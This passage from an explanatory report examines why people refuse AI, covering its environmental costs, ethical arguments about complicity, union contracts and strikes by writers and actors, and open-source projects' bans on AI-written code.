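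A person deciding whether to ask an AI a question can consider the environmental impact of that one question, which is close to nothing. A government deciding whether to approve data centres has to consider the total. The website glia.ca compares AI with the cars of 1926, which were individually trivial but consequential in total. The comparison is fair, but emission standards did more to reduce exhaust than individuals did by not driving. The environmental objection is much stronger against heavy use of agents and video. If a billion people each ran ten agent tasks and got 20 short answers a day, this would take about as much electricity as all the world's data centres are expected to use in 2026.

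Making AI more efficient may not reduce its total energy use. The IEA reports that energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while overall use has kept growing. Georgia Tech describes this as a rebound effect, in which cheaper computing encourages people to invent new uses for it.

Estimates of water use disagree even more. *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?* (Laurent, 2026) reports Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) points out that this omits the water power plants use. At the other extreme, *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (Space Daily, 2026) repeats an estimate of roughly a bottle of water for a 100-word email. Power plants can't explain a gap that wide, because at three litres per kWh, about what researchers assume for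 American electricity, they would add less than one millilitre to Google's figure. Most of the difference probably comes from older, less efficient models and longer answers.

Space Daily also reports a projection that AI will withdraw between 4.2 and 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. But this includes water that later goes back to the river. A data centre in a dry district can still strain the local supply, which is a reason to oppose that particular data centre.

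### Support for companies

Bartz argues in *Exactly how to resist generative AI* that using chatbots enriches companies that have shown contempt for ethics and that exploit people and the planet. This reason doesn't depend on how much electricity a query uses. A customer who thinks a company behaves badly has a reason not to give it $240 a year, whatever the product does.

The obvious reply is that she could use a rival's product or a free account. A free user pays nothing and uses computing power the company pays for, but the company can still count her when it tells investors how popular its product is. She could also download a model and run it on her own computer without paying anyone, though that wouldn't satisfy a writer who objects to how the developer trained the model.

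Some critics reject the idea of a better supplier. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* calls AI "irredeemably harmful". If true, this would justify abstaining from every company's tools, but it would have to apply to interview transcription software as well as ChatGPT. *The AI Resist List*, a collection of actions against AI companies, is more careful. It says AI systems vary as widely as vehicles do, from bicycles to rockets, and focuses its criticism on the large generative systems behind products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

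### Lost skill and human contact

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of chatbots, tells students that handing an assignment to a language model deprives them of what they would have learned by doing it. She also shares the worry that companies want to route all human contact through their products, according to Kritik Bakis' *‘Nobody wants a robot to read them a story!’*. Some evidence supports the concern about learning. Georgia Tech cites a Microsoft Research study in which people who were more confident in generative AI showed less critical thinking, although this link doesn't prove that AI caused the difference.

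Losing a skill is partly a matter of self-interest, and people may choose to let one go, as most of us have with long division. It becomes a moral reason to refuse AI when other people depend on the skill, as patients do on a doctor's, or when the effort is part of what one person owes another. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people who use AI for personal messages strike others as less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even if they are honest about using it. Using AI for practical tasks such as writing code drew far less criticism.

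People who already use AI make similar distinctions. *Resistance to Generative AI* (Wells, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) examines why experienced users sometimes decide against it. Participants first described occasions when they had avoided generative AI, which included eulogies, heartfelt messages, schoolwork and medical advice. In a second survey, people rated how likely they were to use or avoid it in those situations, and how concerned they were about various problems. Worries about output quality, ethics and the loss of human connection all predicted non-use.

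The participants mostly decided case by case whether to use AI, so the study provides little evidence about people who abstain altogether. Its ethical category, which BYU defines as the fear that generative AI is "illegal, dishonest or immoral", is also broad enough to include a student who only fears being accused of cheating. Still, the study suggests that concern for human contact leads people to refuse AI for particular purposes, and that they can do so while still using it for others.

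### Danger to humanity

Bartz and her partner used to argue about whether climate change or fascism was the greatest threat of our time. Both now think it is the AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped make this fear respectable in May 2023, when they signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who believes the statement has a reason not to help pay for the next model.

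But today's chatbots aren't the danger such people fear, and a law that bound every company would do far more than a cancelled subscription. Not all refusers accept that AI threatens humanity's survival. Cecile, who agrees with them about surveillance, exploited labour and carbon emissions, places such fears "somewhere between worrying and delusional" and thinks the other harms are serious enough on their own.

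### Rules and consequences

Many of these reasons concern consequences, but others are closer to rules, such as that nobody should take people's work without asking. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, a Carnegie Mellon-led study, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) examined how 197 people used both kinds of reasoning. Each participant judged whether five possible AI systems, either replacements for workers or personal health tools, should be developed, and explained why.

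Participants were more favourable to the health tools. Among the replacements for workers, 83% approved of an AI IT support specialist, 52% of an AI lawyer and only 38% of an AI primary school teacher. Participants appealed to rules most often for the teacher, in 30% of explanations. One wrote that people need human interaction to learn properly. For IT support, 91% of explanations weighed costs and benefits.

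People in the study who appealed to a rule were more likely to reject a system, while those who weighed benefits and drawbacks were more likely to accept it. The rule may have led people to reject the system, or they may have disliked the idea first and looked for a rule afterwards. Only about 7% of answers about what would change their minds named no condition, so few people held their view unconditionally. Appealing to a rule was not clearly linked to whether people would use the system themselves, so someone who morally objects to building a system may still be willing to use it.

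### Complicity

According to the complicity argument, someone who uses the product of wrongdoing shares in the wrong. The usual comparison is to receiving stolen goods, such as a stolen bicycle. Buying one is wrong partly because it should go back to its owner and partly because buyers make theft profitable. Only the second reason applies to AI. A chatbot user isn't keeping a novel from its author, but her subscription rewards the company that copied it and may help pay for more copying.

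The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome much. The principle fits an AI company's engineers better than its customers. The bomber crews shared a plan to bomb the city, but a customer has no plan to copy anyone's book, and the company did the copying before she opened an account.

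The complicity argument can also seem to apply too widely. A refuser who uses a phone probably depends on miners working in terrible conditions for its battery. Her refusal of AI still has a point, because nobody can avoid every tainted product and it is reasonable to start with those that are easy to give up. But her dependence on those miners makes it harder for her to condemn a colleague who gave up something else instead.

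### Can one person make a difference?

The causal-impotence objection is that one person's abstention changes nothing, so she has no duty to abstain. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended a well-known version in 2005, arguing that a Sunday drive in a fuel-hungry car does no identifiable harm to the climate, although governments should act on emissions. The Soviette's *A call to arms against AI* makes a similar point about its author's long boycott of Apple, which she calls "personally gratifying, socially useless".

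Shelly Kagan's 2011 article *Do I Make a Difference?* answers this kind of objection. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers another crate. A customer who doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more deaths, so she causes one death in expectation. In general, if a firm reacts only to every *N*th customer, and each reaction causes *N* times the average harm per customer, *h*, then each customer's expected harm is (1/*N*) × *Nh* = *h*.

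This is a good answer to the claim that small contributions count for nothing, but it doesn't make them large. The calculation gives an environmental refuser only the average she started with, and for 20 short questions a day, *h* is still about 2.5 kWh a year.

She may not even get that much. Mark Budolfson (2019) pointed out that real supply chains contain so much waste and slack that a single customer's chance of triggering a change may be far below 1 in *N*. AI companies build data centres years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. Because chips and grid connections are scarce, the computing power that an abstainer frees will probably go to another customer. But the IEA expects the pace of construction to depend on what investors believe about future returns. If many people left at once and the disappointing user numbers frightened investors, the effect could go far beyond those people's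 own electricity use.

The prospect of catastrophe makes the calculation even harder. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction would be very valuable, but nobody knows whether cancelling one subscription would reduce that risk at all.

Refusers often reply that the question should be about everyone who refuses. Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* argues that AI's spread isn't inevitable "if enough of us don't engage". Cecile's June 2026 essay addresses people who think this way. She grants that boycotts and regulation might help, but insists that they "will not work" because the technology is too real to uninvent. Her argument is strong against refusers who expect AI to disappear, but weak against those who want to slow it down, keep it out of their own field or force companies to pay for training data. She also thinks that people must adapt to AI but don't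 have to use it.

### Reasons that don't depend on results

Bernard Williams offered the classic defence of integrity in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he declines, a more eager chemist will take it, so refusing makes the results worse. Williams thought a theory that looks only at results can't explain why it matters to George that *he* would be doing the work. An illustrator who won't use image generators may feel the same, even if her clients hire someone who will. Integrity can justify her own refusal, but it gives other people little reason to join her. She can also come to care more about staying blameless than about the people her refusal is supposed to help.

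Societies already accommodate principled refusal in wartime, when a conscientious objector can win exemption from military service without showing that his refusal will shorten the war. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished conscientious refusal from civil disobedience because civil disobedience appeals to the public, while refusal need not. In the same year, the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that exempted only people who objected to all wars. An illustrator who rejects image generators but uses transcription software would fail a similar rule for AI, although her objection may be as sincere as that of someone who avoids AI entirely.

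Some refusers see refusing as a service to others. Willison (2026) quotes Chad Whitacre, an open-source programmer who announced in a typewritten letter that he was leaving technology to live offline, and who called AI "the last straw". Whitacre praises an isolated island people for preserving a way of life that the rest of the world may need again. By this reasoning, only a few people have to keep old skills alive, so nearly everyone else could still use AI.

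One reason to refuse AI is solidarity with people who have been wronged and are asking for support. Avery Kolers argues in *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016) that solidarity requires letting those people decide what form the support should take. It therefore favours avoiding image generators if illustrators ask the public to do so. But if they ask for payment and a new law, it favours signing a petition for those demands, which a supporter can do while still using a chatbot.

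Refusal can also change what other people regard as normal. Bender's NEPC essay *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt* takes its title from a campaign against drunk driving, and treats abstention as something friends can expect of each other. The Kent research suggests that a norm against AI in personal messages already exists, but it is less encouraging for people who want a norm against AI in general. In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention in small online groups. The groups were only agreeing on a name for a face, though, and members lost nothing by changing their minds. AI users would have to give up a tool that many of them find useful.

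### A novelist's decision

Suppose a novelist writing about a Glasgow shipyard in 1934 wants to ask a chatbot 20 questions a day for six months, but will write every sentence herself.

The electricity shouldn't trouble her. Answering her questions would use about 1.2 kWh if the answers were short, less than many tumble dryers use for one load. A reasoning model would use about 17 kWh, still a small part of a household's electricity use.

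Consent matters more, especially if the company trained its model on pirated copies of her books, because paying the company would then reward a wrong against her and her colleagues. The objection is weaker, but still applies, if she uses a free account. Her subscription would probably have little effect on the company, so its expected effects give her only a slight reason to refuse. Integrity gives her a better reason if she would be ashamed to tell other writers what she had done.

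What solidarity requires of her depends on what those writers want. If they have asked colleagues to avoid chatbots entirely, she has a reason to do so. If their complaint is about machine-written novels, using a chatbot to check the price of a tram ticket doesn't betray them. Her example will influence what other writers consider normal only if they hear about it.

She should also consider what she would do without the chatbot. If she would otherwise have paid a researcher or bought a local historian's book, using the chatbot costs that person money. An old shipyard worker's daughter might also tell her something she would never have thought to ask about.

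She has good reasons to refuse, but it would be hard to show that she has a duty to. The case for a duty would be much stronger if she planned to have the chatbot write the novel, since she would then be using other authors' work to compete with them.

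## How have artists, writers and performers refused AI, and what have they won?

Artists, writers and performers have won their strongest protections against AI through strikes and union bargaining, and authors got their largest payment from a lawsuit. Refusing to use AI tools has mostly changed the rules of their own conventions, prizes and marketplaces.

### How far visual artists refuse AI

Harry Jiang, Jordan Taylor and William Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Eighty-five per cent never used generative AI in their work, and 92% strongly disliked it. Not all of the 85% refused on principle. One artist tried image generators while they were still in testing and stopped on learning that their developers had taken artists' work without permission, while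 another gave up because the tools never produced anything usable.

Of the artists, 54% believed that AI had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral. These are the artists' own judgements, and an illustrator who loses half her commissions can't easily tell whether her clients switched to an image generator or had less money to spend.

All these figures probably overstate how strongly artists in general oppose AI. Flyers at a convention and direct requests to trusted artists brought in 35 participants. The other 343 came through social media, where Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, asked artists in the same network to share a sign-up form. The researchers checked these recruits' portfolios to confirm that they were artists, but they may not be typical, since artists who hate AI probably know many others who do.

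The survey's framing may have had a similar effect. The invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which the researchers acknowledge may have attracted people with strong complaints. Participants weren't paid, so artists with no particular view had little reason to take part. About two-thirds of participants were LGBTQ+ and a quarter were disabled, and transgender and disabled Americans tend to be especially critical of AI.

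The survey is more useful for showing what makes refusal easy or hard. About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and a third reported neither. The artists who were discouraged from using AI were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, and one illustrator chose clients who wanted work made without it. Encouragement came more often from formal employers. One respondent's former boss said employees who wanted a future at the company needed to "embrace Ai".

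Artists who never use image generators still have to keep avoiding AI. Clients send some of them AI-generated pictures as a starting point. One graphic designer stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to turn off new features in other software. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's tools altogether for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work.

### Solidarity and call-outs

Only 43 of the surveyed artists belonged to a labour organisation, so most have to refuse alone or rely on informal pressure. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* shows how that pressure works among 15 queer artists in the United States, interviewed between March and May 2024. Eight of them never used generative AI.

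Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, so most were standing by other artists rather than protecting their own income. One woman who had once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept felt guilty and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values".

Some artists also withhold their work. One stopped posting art online and now shares it only in person, which keeps it from AI companies but also from strangers who might have enjoyed or bought it. Fan fiction writers put notes on their stories asking companies not to use them for training, though the participant who described these notes doubted they would stop anybody.

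Artists' communities enforce refusal through call-outs, in which someone reposts a suspicious picture and points to signs that AI made it, such as a hand with six fingers. Using AI can therefore damage an artist's reputation even where no rule forbids it. In Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's survey, a scientific illustrator said that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI.

Call-outs affect artists much more than they affect AI companies. An illustrator who depends on other artists' goodwill has a strong reason to avoid image generators, while an advertising agency that replaces her with an image generator can ignore the criticism. One interviewee wanted artists to spend less time debating whether anyone should use AI and more on workers' rights in the creative industries.

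### Strikes and contracts in the United States

American screenwriters and actors had bargaining power that most illustrators lack. Striking differs from abstaining from AI, because strikers withhold their work from an employer and may still use AI at home. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck from May to September 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, issued its strike order on 13 July and suspended the strike on 9 November.

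Henerson (2026), in the WGA's own magazine, describes AI as a factor in the writers' strike, though it was only one of the issues, alongside pay from streaming. The table shows what the main contracts since then include. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or appearance.

| Contract | Pressure on employers | Main AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| US screenwriters, 2023 | Strike of 148 days | Writers must know when they receive AI material; no compulsory use of AI tools |
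| US screen actors, 2023 | Strike of 118 days | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
| US video game performers, 2025 | Strike of nearly 11 months | Consent and disclosure for digital replicas |
| US screenwriters, 2026 | No strike | Notice when studios license scripts for AI training |
| US screen actors, 2026 | No strike | Limits on wholly synthetic actors; wider protection against replicas |
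| UK film and television performers, 2026 offer | Non-binding vote on refusing scans | Consent for each project; limits on replicas during strikes |

The screenwriters' 2023 contract matters most to principled refusers. Studios promised not to force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. "Jackie Adams", the marketer who gave in because she feared for her career, had no such protection. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The strike won them a choice that most office workers don't have, though some refusers want more than that.

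Video game performers had to strike separately because a different contract covers them. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, blamed the employers for refusing to negotiate fair AI terms. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) says the contract that followed set new standards for AI and digital replicas. AI was the main issue in the dispute, so the strike deserves most of the credit for those standards.

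Unions and studios agreed on the 2026 film and television contracts without strikes. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that an actors' walkout never seemed likely. The actors' new contract covers synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying any identifiable actor. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios say they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The studios would have to show that it adds something a digital replica of a real actor could not.

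That test is open to dispute. A studio might argue, for example, that a synthetic child who never grows up adds value to a long series. But if a studio breaks its commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned, which makes replacing actors just to save money riskier than before.

The actors also closed gaps in their 2023 contract. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage instead of a scan, and the new contract applies the same protections to both. The old contract let studios use a replica to dub an actor into another language without the actor's consent. Productions that start filming from July 2027 will need that consent.

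Both unions won much less on AI training, and neither can veto a licence to train AI on its members' work. Under the WGA contract, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment. The actors have a similar right, but it covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for training publicly available commercial systems. A studio that trained a private model on its own back catalogue wouldn't have to notify the actors under this clause.

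Members accepted these terms by large margins. The screenwriters voted 4,282 to 456 in favour, according to the WGA (2026). More than 90% of the actors who voted backed their contract, although only about 19% of eligible members voted.

Strikes still mattered in 2026, even though neither union held one, because studios knew from 2023 that both were willing to walk out for months. The studios also wanted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, which gave the unions something to trade. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only once the studios had made the extra year worthwhile. Pay rose by only 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year of the contract that followed the 2023 strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension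 Plan*.

SAG-AFTRA doesn't reject AI on principle. It supported a California AI safety bill in 2024, but earlier that year it had signed an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices for video games. SAG-AFTRA told members the agreement would establish protections and terms for digital copies of their voices. An actor who thinks synthetic voices are wrong would see this as helping the other side, but it is close to what an actor who objects only to unauthorised copying was asking for.

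### British actors and the scanner

British actors came closer to bargaining by refusing the technology itself. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked members if they were willing to refuse digital scans on set to win better protection against AI. The ballot went to more than 7,000 performers who had worked since 2021 under Equity's agreement with Pact, the trade body for British producers. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that three-quarters of them voted and 99.6% of those said yes.

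The performers did not have to carry out the threat, because the ballot was only indicative. According to Screen Daily, members would have needed a second, statutory ballot before they could legally take industrial action. The vote measured what they said they would do, and an actor who votes yes at home might find it harder to refuse when a film crew is waiting.

The threat also had limits. According to iAfrica, Pact said that most productions don't scan performers, and that those that do usually need the scans for editing or special effects. Refusing to be scanned would have hurt productions that rely on effects, but made little difference to a domestic drama with few of them. It also wouldn't have fully protected the actors, because a producer can now make a replica from footage of an ordinary performance.

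The Canary (2026) reported that the agreement with Pact still had no AI protections in June 2026. In November, Equity and Pact agreed on a three-year offer. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reports that producers would need an actor's consent for each project that used their digital replica, so actors could no longer sign away every future use at once. Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November, and Equity recommended that they accept it.

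*Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes the union's general secretary, Paul Fleming, who called members "fundamental in shaping the claim" and mentioned their vote for potential industrial action. The vote probably helped secure the protections, but it wasn't the only cause. iAfrica reported that when the result came out, Pact said it had already offered AI terms in line with those in other countries.

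American actors then raised that international standard. Equity had sent a delegation to the Los Angeles talks in April 2026, and after the American vote in June it said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", as Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* reports. The British clause on strikes bars producers from using a replica "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use", and the summary of the American contract has the same phrase. The American contract therefore seems to explain much of what British actors got, and their own vote may explain why Pact agreed to it.

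C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* reports that Equity described the deal as the first collective AI protection for performers in UK film and television. But the union had already negotiated a deal covering AI for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

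A contract binds only the producers who sign it, so it can't stop a stranger from putting Judi Dench's face in a fake advertisement. On 30 November 2026, Dench and other actors asked the UK government to act against malicious deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). They want "personality rights", which would let anyone, including politicians and members of the public, object to an unauthorised AI copy of themselves. Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed the letter, while The Guardian counted just over two dozen signatories, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The Guardian may have counted only the famous names. The campaign is purely lobbying, and signatories don't have to give up anything to join.

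### Bans and labels

Artists have had quicker success with organisations that depend on them. One digital artist in Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's survey said most conventions now ban AI from their "artist alleys", the rows of tables where artists sell their work. San Diego Comic-Con used to allow AI-generated pictures in its art show if they weren't for sale, but banned them completely in January 2026 after artists complained.

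The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which runs the Nebula Awards, changed course even faster. In December 2025 it announced that authors could enter work written partly with a language model if they disclosed the model's use. Writers were furious, and within days the association excluded such work.

In both cases the result came mainly from protest, helped by the possibility that artists or writers would leave. Hirschman thought complaints carry more weight when people could plausibly go elsewhere, and an art show can't run without artists. A film studio that can generate its own pictures has less to fear from an illustrator's anger.

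Music platforms had commercial reasons too. In January 2026, Bandcamp, a website where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned music made wholly or mostly by AI. Its customers want to support human musicians, so the ban protects its business as well as the musicians. The streaming service Deezer still accepts AI-generated songs but labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. In 2025 it estimated that most plays of these songs were fraudulent, generated by automated accounts to collect royalties. Deezer would have acted against this fraud even if no musician had objected to AI on principle.

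Other organisations label human work instead. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on books they wrote themselves, even if they used AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The mark depends largely on the author's word, since nobody can prove from a finished book that a chatbot wrote none of it.

A label can turn refusal into a selling point. One illustrator in the survey said that the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers", because people cared more about handmade things than the illustrator had expected. But 75% of respondents thought AI had made their jobs or client base less secure.

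### What refusal costs artists

Bans and call-outs depend on people recognising AI-generated pictures, and people often get this wrong. One interviewee had seen artists receive replies calling their genuine work AI. Some artists now film themselves drawing, or adopt a more distinctive style, to defend themselves. A digital artist in the survey records the creation of most pieces for the same reason. Artists who refuse AI therefore have to do extra work to prove it.

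Even fairly careful judges can accuse many innocent artists when few entries are made with AI. Suppose a convention that bans AI art receives 1,000 pictures, 50 of them made with AI. If its judges spot 90% of the AI pictures and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will catch 45 offenders and accuse about 48 honest artists, so more than half of the accusations would be false. If an accusation were enough to end an illustrator's career, the ban could harm refusers as much as the people it targets.

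Artists can also lose work by refusing AI, although the survey doesn't show how often. Sixty-one per cent reported disruption to their employment or business. One art director wrote that an employer had fired them, and a costume designer planned to leave the field because employers were "actively replacing me [with] chatGPT". These losses result from employers' use of AI, and using the tools might not have saved either job.

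A third of the artists also said that clients or employers now expected work sooner. An artist who draws everything by hand may have to meet a deadline that her client set with an image generator in mind, or turn the job down.

### The French call for a boycott

In July 2026 about 150 French public figures called for a boycott of generative AI. They included the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the comics artist Enki Bilal and the novelist Hervé Le Tellier, along with lawyers and elected politicians. According to Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026), they objected to the use of creative work without consent, environmental damage and the growing insecurity of creative jobs.

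This is a call for abstention rather than a selective boycott, and it is part of a wider French protest. In February 2025, the philosopher Éric Sadin organised a counter-summit in Paris at the same time as the international AI summit that President Emmanuel Macron supported. There, translators, journalists and teachers described how automation was already affecting their work.

Clubic sympathises with the signatories' complaints but doubts that a boycott will work, because AI is hard to avoid in other products and businesses buy it as well as the public. A reader in Lyon who follows Ernaux's example has no influence over the software her bank uses. Clubic would put more effort into law and regulation.

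The call has brought publicity, but there is no sign that it has won a concession from an AI company, though that may be too much to expect of a campaign only a few months old. Famous writers can make abstention more respectable, which could help a young translator who wants to refuse AI but worries about looking old-fashioned. They also risk much less than she does, since a writer like Ernaux can turn down a chatbot without losing clients.

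### Britain's copyright dispute

British musicians and writers have had more influence by lobbying the government. In December 2024 ministers proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The creative industries objected that this reversed the normal rule, under which a company must get permission first. A songwriter would have had to find out how to opt out, do it for every song and trust companies to comply.

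On 25 February 2025, the last day of the government's consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album called *Is This What We Want?* The tracks were recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, and their titles together formed a demand that the government not legalise music theft. The musicians carried on making music and used the silent album to draw attention to this demand.

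The dispute then moved to Parliament, where Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, led an attempt to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords backed her several times, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to defeat her. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the disclosure rule, though it required ministers to report on copyright and AI.

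Only 3% of respondents to the government's consultation supported its preferred option, and 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. Campaigners had urged creative workers to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they did show ministers how much organised opposition the plan would face. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

This was a real victory for lobbying, but a defensive one. Copyright law stayed as it was, and musicians gained neither payment nor a right to know whether a company had used their songs. In its petition for personality rights, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, Equity complains that enforcement of the existing law is "completely lacking".

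Suing AI companies in Britain has not filled that gap. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy.

Authors did better in the United States. After the ruling in Andrea Bartz's case against Anthropic, the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had a strong claim because Anthropic had kept pirated copies, whether or not they used its chatbot themselves.

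## Why do some software projects and academics refuse AI?

Software projects that refuse AI-written code mostly do so because their maintainers can't tell whether contributors understand the code or have the right to submit it. Academics who refuse AI mostly want to protect learning and independent research. Many people in both groups also have ethical objections, but these rarely appear in software projects' written rules.

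### How a stranger's code gets in

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. Anyone can propose a change, but only a small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, can accept one.

Suppose a student finds a bug in QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another. She writes a correction, called a patch, and emails it to the project. Other developers read it and often ask her to revise it. If a maintainer accepts the patch, it reaches everyone who installs the next version.

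The student also has to sign her patch. QEMU's *Code provenance* requires contributors to add a line with their name, certifying that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to submit it. The wording comes from the standard Developer's Certificate of Origin. The maintainer checks that the line is there, but he can't easily check that it's true. He has to trust the student about where the code came from and trust that she can explain it if something breaks a month later. AI makes it harder to trust her, because she can now submit code that she neither wrote nor understands.

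### Four projects' rules

Gentoo and NetBSD, two free operating systems, restricted AI-written code in spring 2024. QEMU followed in June 2025 with a documentation patch titled *define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*. The programming language Zig had a ban by April 2026.

| Project | What contributors may not submit | Exceptions | Last confirmed in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Anything made with the help of AI language tools | Gentoo may still distribute AI software, and software whose own developers use AI | April 2025 |
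| NetBSD | AI-generated code | Written approval from the project's core team | September 2024 |
| QEMU | Anything that includes or derives from AI output | AI for research, analysis and debugging, if none of its output is in the patch | October 2026 |
| Zig | AI-written code or prose, and bugs found with AI | None | October 2026 |

Gentoo's council voted unanimously for its ban, as Górny reported in *AI policy approved* (2024). NetBSD's rule is milder because the core team can still approve AI output. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) treats such output as "tainted", the project's term for code that may not be free to use.

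Zig has the strictest policy. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a short version that covered proposed changes and comments on the bug tracker. By July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* also banned using a language model to fix spelling, paraphrasing what a model wrote, and sharing ideas that came from a chatbot. Contributors may post in their own language, and readers may translate those posts with any tool they like, but contributors may not post English text written by a chatbot.

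Projects often copy each other's rules. Hrdina's *Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* proposed that libvirt, which manages virtual machines, adopt QEMU's text almost unchanged. On 11 November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans. The list relies partly on readers' suggestions, so it has probably missed many, but even 2,200 projects would be a very small share of the world's open-source software.

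Some of the people behind these bans don't refuse AI on principle. One of the 22 projects is a collection of add-ons for the chatbot Claude, and the collection's maintainers stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because they were getting too many. Another, the search engine Meilisearch, advertises its own AI features and refuses AI-generated content only from outsiders.

### Who owns the code?

QEMU bans AI-generated code because of copyright concerns. Companies train AI models on code published under many licences, and a model sometimes reproduces a passage closely. A contributor who submits a model's code can't know whether it copies somebody's work, so QEMU doubts that she can honestly sign the Developer Certificate of Origin.

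Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) raises the same concern, along with the possibility that nobody owns AI-written code. Much free software has a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Only a copyright owner can enforce that condition, and American courts have held that a work without a human author has no copyright. If AI wrote most of a program, a company might be able to distribute an improved version without sharing its code.

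Other projects use the same certificate and allow AI. OpenInfra's *AI policy*, from a foundation that supports cloud software, welcomes AI tools as long as an accountable person understands the contribution and signs it. The developers of Linux, the most widely used open-source operating system, ask contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, and only a person may sign the certificate. These projects accept the legal uncertainty and make the contributor responsible for it, but this doesn't help her find out whether her code is a copy.

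Some QEMU developers want to relax the project's policy against AI-generated contributions. In September 2025, *add an exception for non-creative AI changes* proposed exempting mechanical edits, but the exemption never entered the policy. In May 2026, *relax policy on AI-generated contributions* (Bonzini, 2026) proposed a broader exemption. Contributors could have used AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, with a line disclosing what they had used it for. Larger contributions would have needed a maintainer's agreement.

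Bonzini argued that a complete ban had become harder to justify as the tools improved, and that projects which accept AI-written code haven't had serious legal trouble. Their experience is some evidence that the legal risk is low, though a copied passage can go unnoticed for years. He also admitted that individual developers lack a company's legal backing, and that even a baseless dispute would distract them from their work.

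Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting individual maintainers approve larger AI contributions. He argued that if the ban is meant to save maintainers work, a maintainer can reasonably choose to take on more, but if it is meant to keep out infringing code, one maintainer's choice puts the entire project at risk. Maydell also disliked AI-written documentation, because documentation should record what the developers intended and no automatic test can check it. A colleague, Michael Tsirkin, replied that AI was "super helpful" to people who aren't native English speakers. QEMU still had its full ban in October.

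### The reviewer's time

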